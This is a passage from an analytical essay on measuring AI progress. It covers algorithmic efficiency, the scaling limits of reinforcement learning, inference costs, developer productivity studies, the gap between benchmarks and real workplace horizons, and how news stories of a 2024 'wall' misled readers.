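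They then trained models of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But the modern transformer's advantage over an early transformer hardly changed with size. Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in logarithms |
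|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| The other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The second row refers to a correction in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been building models too large for their training data. That mistake also wasted more computing as budgets grew. Together, the three rows give a gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer's 20,000-fold advantage in the Epoch AI essay comes from an earlier version of the study and a larger computing budget.

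These shares are uncertain because none of the models had more than 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could shrink the gap. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, which is 6.5 times the total that Gundlach and colleagues found. Better data may account for some of the difference.

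Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying these gains gives 44, but the newest data and recipe together made training only about 15 times as efficient over the six years, a gain of about 57% a year. As in the ablations, multiplying gains measured separately overstates the total.

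The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, and Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Patel and Han also suspect that data quality matters less for large models and that improvements to the models themselves matter more. The evidence so far suggests rare, large gains from architecture and a steady accumulation of smaller ones, many from data.

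### Why gains that grow with scale blur the line

A breakthrough whose advantage grows with scale can look like a refinement in small experiments, as the transformer did next to the LSTM. Later, the refinement of making transformers larger can be mistaken for a new breakthrough, because it increases the benefit of the original one.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, with training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the measured advantage of transformer models over the LSTM grows by 63% a year even if nobody invents anything. The same series of models has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, which implies no algorithmic progress. An estimate of software progress therefore means little unless readers know which older method it uses for comparison.

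This also affects how much progress slows when spending does. Suppose the growth of training compute falls from 4.1-fold to twofold a year. If software still contributed a 1.63-fold gain each year, effective compute would grow 3.3-fold instead of 6.7-fold, and the pace of progress, measured in logarithms, would fall by 38%. But if that software gain comes from scaling up the transformer, it would shrink to about 1.27-fold, and the pace would fall by half, because slower spending would slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress.

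### Reasoning models as a test case

Reasoning models look like a breakthrough because they gained so much from so little reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that it added only about 1% to the training cost of the first ones. It let them make good use of chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem) about 30 times as long as before. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that further reinforcement learning enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute.

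However, reinforcement learning and language models were both already familiar, and the models had to improve before the combination could work. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to success, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries has a 1% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If it solves the problem once in 20 tries, the chance is over 99%. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. On this account, years of refinement made an old idea workable.

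The size of the first gain is ambiguous too. The Epoch AI essay estimates that it was roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics tests. Compute budgets that grow fivefold a year increase tenfold in 17 months, so scaling could plausibly have produced a similar gain. But OpenAI also tried scaling with GPT-4.5, which by Ord's account used about ten times the usual compute for pre-training (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) and still did not take the lead from reasoning models. Combining familiar parts achieved what enlarging the older kind of model did not, which supports the label "breakthrough".

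The dates are harder to explain because the fitted break in the ECI falls in April 2024, five months before the first public reasoning model. The fitting method and the slow year after GPT-4 account for part of the gap.

There may be real causes as well. Companies could have used reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they released models that reason at length, and cleaner data could have helped too. But better data should also have sped up ordinary models, whose ECI trend kept rising by only about 6 points a year. Training compute is an unlikely cause, since Genewein and colleagues report that it grew steadily in the largest runs, by about fourfold a year for a decade. Reasoning models remain the best explanation for the faster pace after September 2024, though companies also began spending more on inference in the same months.

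### Why the acceleration might be temporary

Ord argues that reinforcement learning produced rapid gains because companies started with so little of it. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fits this pattern, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

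Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore improves performance about as much as letting the model reason three times as long. The cost of that increase depends on how much reinforcement learning was already being used.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pre-training | Total training compute, relative to pre-training | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
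| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5-fold |

In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had reached the third row. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Beyond that point, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget.

Ord infers two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning between o1 and GPT-5, which came out less than a year apart. If growth then falls from 100-fold to fivefold a year, reinforcement learning would contribute about 35% as much as before. Reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the ECI, 8 more than ordinary models. If all 8 came from the growth of reinforcement learning, the frontier's pace would drop to about 9 points a year, by a rough calculation.

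Epoch AI replies that the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. In one set of experiments, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as an older one, though at a far smaller scale than o1. If companies achieved the same improvement, the pace in the calculation above would be nearly 12 points a year instead of 9.

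### Can spending on inference keep rising?

If reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to scale up, companies can still let models compute for longer, but they pay for that every time somebody uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated these costs from a chart METR had published with its GPT-5 results. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need to do it, which gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a wage.

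GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same rate as the human engineers. The longer tasks are 2.7 times as long and cost about 25 times as much in total. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. Ord concludes that part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending that can't keep rising. He also notes that the chart covers few models and that METR's estimates of some OpenAI prices may have been several times too high.

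Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reasonably points out that longer tasks take more work for people too, so the important question is whether AI's cost rises as a share of the human cost. Redwood suspects that most gains in 2025 did not require a higher share, but the post's charts use invented data. Ord's hourly rates, which already adjust for task length, do tend to be higher for models with longer horizons. This pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on few models and doubtful prices.

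Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are expensive at first but doubts they stay expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. If costs fall tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $500 two years later.

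Falling costs raise Ord's limit without removing it. If the same computation becomes five times cheaper each year, a company can offer five times as much of it at the old price. On the o1 chart, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from 20% to 80%, so a fivefold increase gives about a third of that gain. But some of the savings come from smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI warns that these tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

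### The forecasts so far

On February 16, 2026, Ord forecast "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He thought reinforcement learning could still grow tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that. At the growth rate he infers between o1 and GPT-5, those two steps would take about a year, which fits his dates. He acknowledged that a new way of using compute might take over, but did not want to count on one arriving in time.

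If the pace since 2024 continues, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models reaches 170 points in January 2027, but its reply contains no forecast for the frontier. METR was also more optimistic than Ord in its November 2026 assessment. It found no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

The data for 2026 show no slowdown. GPT-6 Astra was on the ECI trend in September, and progress in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up. This is weak evidence against Ord's view, but it hardly refutes a forecast of "not necessarily much" slowdown. If the pace had dropped from 14 to 12 points a year in January, the frontier would have been only 1.3 points lower by September, well within the error of a single score.

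Next year will be a better test. If the frontier rose 9 points a year, it would fall below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, about 4 points under the trend line, after roughly nine months. At 12 points a year, this would take about two years. Anthropic may be on a later schedule than OpenAI. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's recent speed-up comes from large-scale reinforcement learning, that speed-up could later fade for the same reason.

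Slower growth in training compute could also slow AI progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecast that this growth would slow around 2029 as investment or chip production reached its limits, and that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years later.

Even if benchmark scores are still rising in a straight line in 2027, that would not fully rule out the slowdown that concerns Ord. He expects the scores to understate it, because reinforcement learning favours tasks with checkable answers. Abilities that nobody tests or trains for may already be improving more slowly.

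## Why do impressions, test scores and results at work disagree?

People can misjudge whether AI speeds up their own work, even just after finishing it. METR found this in a randomized trial in the first half of 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the developers chose jobs from their own to-do lists, split them into tasks of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers recorded their screens, reported the time they spent and, after each task with AI, estimated how much time the AI had saved them.

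Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results as percentages. The table applies them to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' own forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

METR assigned the tasks at random, so the developers could not save the easy ones for AI. But they knew when they were using it, which may have changed how they worked. METR checked 20 features of the experiment that might have caused the slowdown, and concluded that the experiment's design was unlikely to be the main cause.

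The slowdown is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 39-minute gap between what they believed and what was measured is still relevant, although Kwa attributes part of it to their inexperience with AI.

When METR followed up in 2026, it struggled to find developers who would work without AI. Kwa says their preference for the tools had become strong enough to rule out a randomized trial. Low compliance biases the result. If AI halves the time on half of tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% on average. But if developers withhold half of the tasks that AI helps with from the study, because they don't want to risk doing them by hand, the measured saving drops to 17%. METR (2026) therefore planned shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, as well as studies of usage records and better questionnaires.

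The developers' reluctance shows that they value the tools. But the developers of 2025 also believed that AI was helping them, so reluctance alone doesn't show how much the tools speed up the work.

### How much is a twelvefold gain worth?

Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) said that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both answers can be right. Suppose a web page for monitoring experiments would save a researcher one hour of other work. Building it by hand would take ten hours, so nobody would bother, but with AI it takes half an hour. The researcher can truthfully report a 20-fold speed-up on that task, but has gained only half an hour. Kwa reports that people at METR often generate code of this kind, such as code that charts all the dependencies between a project's tasks.

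The respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The trial was under way at the earlier date, and it measured a negative effect on experienced developers. The two studies covered different people and jobs, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but METR saw reasons to doubt the size of the estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

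Anthropic's staff have reported far larger gains. Todd gives a median of 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a geometric mean of 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. By October, the average was about 12 times with the best internal model. The Indian Express notes that this was double their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

According to Infobae, METR considers the twelvefold figure very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into answering informal Slack polls and partly because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already objected to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Todd suspects that such surveys also attract the people who use AI most.

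One could try to correct the poll answers for overconfidence. In the 2025 trial, developers thought they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI but actually worked 0.84 times as fast. That is an overstatement by a factor of 1.5, which would reduce twelvefold to eightfold. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the fourfold gain reported for Mythos Preview was really about 1.6, an overstatement by a factor of 2.5, which would reduce twelvefold to about fivefold. If the factor stayed constant, the rise from 2 to 12 would be real even though both numbers were too high. But the respondents, the questions and the type of average all varied between polls, so the rise is hardly better evidence than the numbers themselves.

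A question about a concrete trade may produce more careful answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If the remaining 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, agents multiply each person's contribution by about 1.7. That is close to the answers in METR's survey and far from 12. But nobody had to make the trade, and OpenAI's researchers used different models from Anthropic's.

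Evidence from changes in behaviour avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) says that several teams held office hours to help colleagues fix failed experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Agents had evidently taken over much of the troubleshooting, but attendance doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

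### Why users miss progress and see leaps

A model can improve a lot without its users noticing if it already answered their questions well. On the logistic curve, one unit of ability raises success from 27% to 50% on a hard task, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% on an easy one. Someone who asks 20 easy questions a week would see an error about every three weeks before the improvement and every seven or eight weeks after it. They would need months to be confident that anything had changed.

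The time horizon grows mainly through tasks that most people never try. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a predicted success rate of 96% on tasks that take a person one minute. Someone who used it only for such tasks would have gained almost nothing from Opus 4.6, even though the 50% time horizon more than doubled. In specialist fields, users also need to be experts to recognise a better answer. Few people could tell a correct proof of a research-level theorem from a convincing wrong one.

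The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* reports that OpenAI made a similar point in 2025. The company argued that most people still saw AI as chatbots and better search, while its systems could solve problems that take experts hours. OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that its products are better than they seem, but the argument is sound and helps explain why GPT-5 disappointed so many users.

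Many people also use models well behind the frontier because they are cheaper or faster. The 13-point gap on the ECI between GPT-5.5 Instant and the older GPT-5.4 equals about eleven months of progress at the recent pace. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that nobody outside the companies can try the strongest models.

People often make the opposite error, seeing a leap where performance rose steadily, when they hand over whole jobs. Suppose a job has 20 steps and takes two hours by hand. Delegating it to an AI agent takes the user one hour of writing instructions and checking the result. If the agent gets any step wrong, the user then has to do the whole job by hand. If p is the probability that the agent gets every step right, the user spends an average of 60 + 120 × (1 − p) minutes. Suppose also that each release cuts the agent's errors by about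 a third.

| Release | Errors per step | Jobs with no errors | Average time if delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 15% | 162 minutes |
| 2 | 6% | 29% | 145 minutes |
| 3 | 4% | 44% | 127 minutes |
| 4 | 2.7% | 58% | 111 minutes |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70% | 97 minutes |

Each release cuts the average time by 14 to 18 minutes, but only the fourth brings it below the two hours the job takes by hand. A sensible user delegates none of these jobs with release 3 and all of them with release 4. Release 4 therefore seems like a leap to that user, even though it improved no more than the others did.

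In general, delegation saves time once p exceeds the time for instructions and checking divided by the time the job takes by hand. Here the threshold is 50%. A user who needs only 30 minutes for instructions and checking has a threshold of 25% and would switch at release 2, while one who needs 90 minutes would still do the job by hand after release 5. People can therefore disagree sharply about the same model without any of them being wrong.

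This may also help explain the 2025 trial. Developers who know a project well can do a task quickly by hand, and a mature project needs careful checks, so an AI tool has to be very good to save them time. The same tools may have helped people on unfamiliar or less demanding work, and Second Thoughts gives the opinion that at least some of the huge gains people reported were real.

When many people in one profession report a leap at the same time, AI has probably become good enough to do a typical job in that profession. Programmers reported such a leap with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, while the ECI stayed on trend. Their enthusiasm was good evidence that agents had become useful for programming, but weak evidence that AI was improving faster.

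### Test scores and work inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, Ramez Naam made the most direct attempt to compare benchmark results with records of real work. Naam converted models' ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For matching models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

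The ratios depend on which model's score he converts. For the frontier of September 1, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those internal horizons are therefore only about 12 and 9 minutes, so the ratios of 33 and 41 correspond to benchmark-based horizons of a little over six hours.

METR did not measure any of these benchmark-based horizons. Naam addresses the objection that the ECI may not be the best starting point. The index includes subjects such as mathematics, and the conversion turns small errors in points into large errors in hours. But a gap remains even without the ECI. METR measured an 80% horizon of just over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, at least five times OpenAI's 12 minutes, even though the model was eight months old when OpenAI's latest data ended.

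OpenAI and METR also define success differently. METR gives an agent a fixed task, lets it work without help and has software mark the result. OpenAI's September report uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents did what researchers asked. It also estimates how long a person would have needed and leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Mistakes in apparently finished work can be hard to spot, as TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes, so the classifier may count some failures as successes.

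Human help also affects the measured success rate. In the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Counting only unaided successes, as the November headline figures do, therefore cuts the success rate on such tasks by more than half. This makes the data more comparable with METR's tests, where nobody helps. But a researcher may also step in because the plan changed, which is not the agent's fault.

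OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check of Naam's result. The table's last two rows come from fitting METR's logistic curve to the two success rates above them, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two bands.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
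| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and barely rose in seven months, which fits his claim that the gap between benchmarks and work is widening. At 50% success, the horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months, compared with about four months in METR's tests. The same records therefore show either near-stagnation or rapid progress, depending on the success rate.

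The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because the calculation extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If success on the longest tasks in October had been 30% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, more than twice as long, even though the agents had done worse. OpenAI also tracks tasks of other lengths, and results for short ones would give a much more reliable estimate of the 80% horizon.

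Another objection is that some real requests are impossible, because the data may not exist or the instructions may be too vague for anyone to follow. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could reach at most 80%. Excluding such tasks from the October figures would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44, which would explain a factor of 2.7, well short of the full factor of 33.

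Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people could matter about as much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. If both problems were at their worst and shifted the results in the same direction, Naam's ratio for OpenAI would still be about 5.

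Naam also considers the suggestion that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in his data, but this can't explain much of the gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at METR's pace. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models were level on the ECI in October. Anthropic's unreleased models may be ahead of the public ones, but hardly by 20 months.

The most likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that real work is harder for AI than test tasks that take a person equally long. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences, including that few of its tasks involve scarce resources or severe penalties for mistakes. Lee adds that goals may change during a project and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to choices such as which new research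 direction to pursue, because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of the software projects used in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. If they rejected half however long the task was, an agent's success rate at work could never exceed 50%, so it would have no 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time). METR cautions that better prompting or some human feedback might have made more of the changes acceptable.

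Average success rates across many kinds of work can also change when the model stays the same. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the total, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents were no better. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its improvement. OpenAI's September report had already noted a marked rise in the use of agents for monitoring. Changes in delegation can also hide improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

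The internal records are good evidence that benchmark-based horizons overstate how long a task people can safely hand over to AI. They are weaker evidence about pace, because the estimate changes with the success rate and the mix of tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research at Google but has not significantly accelerated the whole process.

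### Discoveries, software and revenue

If AI makes research and programming much more productive, the results should eventually appear outside the companies. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate.

Records of discoveries have the advantage that nobody designed them as a test of AI, and a new theorem or newly found security flaw is useful whatever produced it. But discoveries are often rare, so chance can noticeably change the yearly count. If a field averages 16 a year, the count typically varies by about 4 through chance alone. A rise from 16 to 24 could easily be luck, while a doubling to 32 would be fairly convincing evidence of a real change.

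A higher count of published discoveries doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model. People may run the same model on more problems, or turn to a field because AI has made it fashionable. Publication also takes time, because mathematicians need to write up and check a proof, and security researchers usually let a company repair a flaw before they publish it. The count may therefore reflect what models could do several months earlier.

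Outsiders can also count software releases. But writing code is only part of producing a release, so a large rise in the amount of code written may lead to a much smaller rise in releases.

A formula that Kwa applied to Anthropic's researchers shows how much less total output can grow than code output. If coding made up a share β of the work before AI and everything else stays the same, multiplying code output by M multiplies total output by M<sup>β</sup>. Suppose AI quadruples the code a company writes. Total output doubles if coding made up half of the work, but rises by only 41% if coding made up a quarter and the rest was work such as planning, testing and agreeing on what to build.

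Some of the extra code may also be padding. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.83, Kwa calculates that the eightfold rise in code merged by Anthropic's staff would shrink to 4.4-fold. His estimate of the gain in researchers' output would then fall from 2.8 to about 2.

Release counts treat a small bug fix the same as a new product, so they may not rise when a team uses AI to build larger features. Downloads better reflect what users value, but they lag behind releases and depend on marketing and on how much software people have time to try.

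By OpenAI's own count, the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026. The company points out that available computing power had also grown a lot, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from better agents. The count also doesn't show whether the extra experiments were useful.

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A company can train a model to do well on a test, but it can't easily persuade other businesses to keep paying for something useless. He adds that competition from open models tends to hold prices below what AI is worth to buyers, so revenue is more likely to understate AI's value than exaggerate it.

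Revenue is a much less reliable measure of pace. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew faster in early 2026 than in 2025, but the ECI's frontier did not speed up. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualized rate of 81-fold. Nothing suggests that its models became three times as capable. Programmers had begun to trust agents with whole jobs, and crossing a threshold like that can bring in many customers at once. Todd doubted that this rate could last, because there was not enough computing power to serve so many new users.

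Prices can also rise for reasons other than better AI. Todd estimates that Claude Code can do an hour-long programming job for $0.30 that would cost $30 if done by a person. With such a large difference, a company could raise its prices, and so its revenue, without improving its model or losing many customers. Todd also tracks the rental price of AI chips, which usually falls by about 30% a year but had risen by 30% in four months when he wrote in spring 2026. More valuable AI could explain the rise, but so could a temporary chip shortage.

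Revenue can also lag far behind capability because businesses need time to approve, buy and learn to use a product. If a tenth of the businesses that could benefit from a model use it today and that share doubles every year, revenue will double each year for three years even if the model never improves.

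## What goes wrong when headlines are read as a trend?

In November 2024, news reports said that AI progress was slowing. In August 2025, much of the public considered GPT-5 a flop, and by the spring of 2026 people were talking about sudden acceleration. Epoch AI's ECI scores show hardly any of these swings. The table shows how much the public frontier gained in the six months before and after each episode. At the pace since September 2024, the frontier gains 7 points every six months.

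| Episode | Mood | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters report on scaling, November 11, 2024 | Slowdown | 9.0 points | 10.4 points |
| Release of GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | Disappointment | 7.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 | Acceleration | 8.3 points | About 8 points |

Frontier scores rose most around the time a slowdown was reported. But the difference between two models' scores is uncertain by about 4 points, so none of these half-years clearly differs from the others. Someone who saw only the scores would have had no reason to change their mind about the pace of progress.

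### The "wall" of November 2024

The first report, from The Information, made the fairly narrow claim that the improvement of large language models, the "basic building blocks" of AI products, appeared to be slowing, and that OpenAI was working on new techniques to make up for it. Much of the concern was about an unreleased OpenAI model code-named Orion. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, Orion matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

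Reuters and Bloomberg soon added their own reporting. In Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, an early advocate of scaling, said that the gains from larger pre-training runs had plateaued. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, described OpenAI's trouble with Orion and reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. It also reported that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

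The sceptics therefore had more evidence than one disappointing model. Three competitors had run into trouble at the same time, and a shortage of new, high-quality data produced by people was a plausible common cause. Gary Marcus told TIME that AI had "hit a wall", something he had warned of since 2022. Three months later, an article in Fortune (2025) made a similar case using xAI's new Grok 3, which described an earthquake in Montana that had never happened and could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

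The sceptics were right that making conventional models larger was no longer enough to lead the field. GPT-4.5, a large conventional model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137.6 on the ECI. That was 5 points below o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

But even ordinary models were still improving. Their record rose by 8 points in the twelve months to late October 2024 and by another 3 points with GPT-4.5, though better data and fine-tuning may explain much of this. Meanwhile, reasoning models had become the most capable. Five weeks after the Reuters report, the full version of o1 beat the previous record by 6 points, about five months of progress at the recent pace. If Epoch AI is right that the ECI began rising faster in April 2024, the stories about a slowdown appeared seven months after progress sped up.

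Readers who saw a general slowdown had mistaken a slowdown in one method for a slowdown in AI progress overall. The stories contained the information needed to avoid this mistake. Much of the Reuters report was about reasoning models, and it quoted OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times as large and training it 100,000 times as long. Bloomberg's article, however, mentioned o1 only near the end.

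The need for a new approach does not by itself show that progress has hit a wall. The energy of particle accelerators kept rising on trend even though physicists repeatedly needed new types of machine. Yet Persuasion's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?* presented o1 as evidence of a wall, arguing that the need for a new approach revealed how serious the problem was.

Some of the disappointment also came from inflated hopes. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told TIME that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AI to be able to write a doctoral thesis by then. He pointed out that GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3, with about 100 times the training compute. GPT-4 was only 19 months old when he spoke, so a comparable leap was not yet due on that schedule. Another hundredfold increase in compute would have required up to a million AI chips, more than any known cluster had.

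### How one leak becomes many stories

The Information's report reached most people through other outlets. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) summarised it, and Digital Trends then cited TechCrunch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened with the much broader claim that language models seemed to have "hit a ceiling" and that the slowdown affected the whole industry.

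The stories kept coming for weeks. On November 14, Reuters reissued its report, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), with a note at the top that only the formatting had changed. *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (The Star, 2024) described a "quietly growing belief" in Silicon Valley on November 18. On November 26, *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) cited multiple reports and concluded that evidence was mounting. *OpenAI Orion Model Evaluation Setbacks Spark Industry Concerns* (eWeek, 2024) retold the original leak on November 28.

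A Bayesian calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much such stories should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is slowing. A "wall" story has a 90% chance of appearing if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't. In 100 such situations, 20 involve a slowdown and produce 18 stories, while the other 80 produce 48. Of the 66 stories, 18, or 27%, coincide with a real slowdown, so reading one should raise the reader's belief from 20% to 27%.

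Stories about a slowdown are likely even when there is no slowdown, because news favours surprises and training runs that go as planned seldom make headlines. Suppose four leading companies each have an independent 20% chance of a badly disappointing major training run in any half-year. The chance of at least one such disappointment is then 59%, even if the field as a whole is progressing steadily.

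Retellings add almost no evidence, because editors repeat a striking story whether or not it is right. Suppose each outlet has a 95% chance of repeating the story if progress is slowing and a 94% chance if it isn't. The table compares this with other evidence a reader might see.

| What the reader sees | Belief in a slowdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One "wall" story | 27% |
| The story and ten retellings | 29% |
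| The same, with each retelling mistaken for independent evidence | 96% |
| No "wall" story at all | 6% |
| No news, but a new record model below Epoch AI's 90% interval | 67% |

In the last row, a score that low has a 5% chance if the trend continues and an assumed 40% chance if progress has slowed. One such measurement would be much stronger evidence than all the stories together. Finding no "wall" stories would also be more informative than finding one, because under these assumptions a slowdown nearly always produces at least one.

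Some of the November 2024 reports were independent, since Reuters and Bloomberg had their own sources, and trouble at three companies is much better evidence than trouble at one. If each of four companies had the same 20% chance of a bad run in a given half-year, and their problems were unrelated, at least three would have one at the same time less than 3% of the time. A shared cause was therefore likely. But the companies all relied on pre-training with ever more data, so their trouble was better evidence of a problem with that method than of a slowdown in AI progress as a whole.

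In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote that the change of mood was based on very little new information. They suggested several reasons for its timing. GPT-4 had finished training more than two years earlier, so companies could no longer credibly say that its successors were just a little late. Once one company had admitted to problems, others could do so more easily, and they could point to the new method behind o1. If this is right, the burst of stories in November shows when it became easier for companies to admit a problem, which may have been long after the problem arose.

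They also listed reasons why a company might train a larger model and not release it. The model might be too weak, but the company might also have had technical failures during training, or still be trying to improve the model through fine-tuning. A leak that a model is late or disappointing rarely shows which of these is true.

### The disappointment over GPT-5

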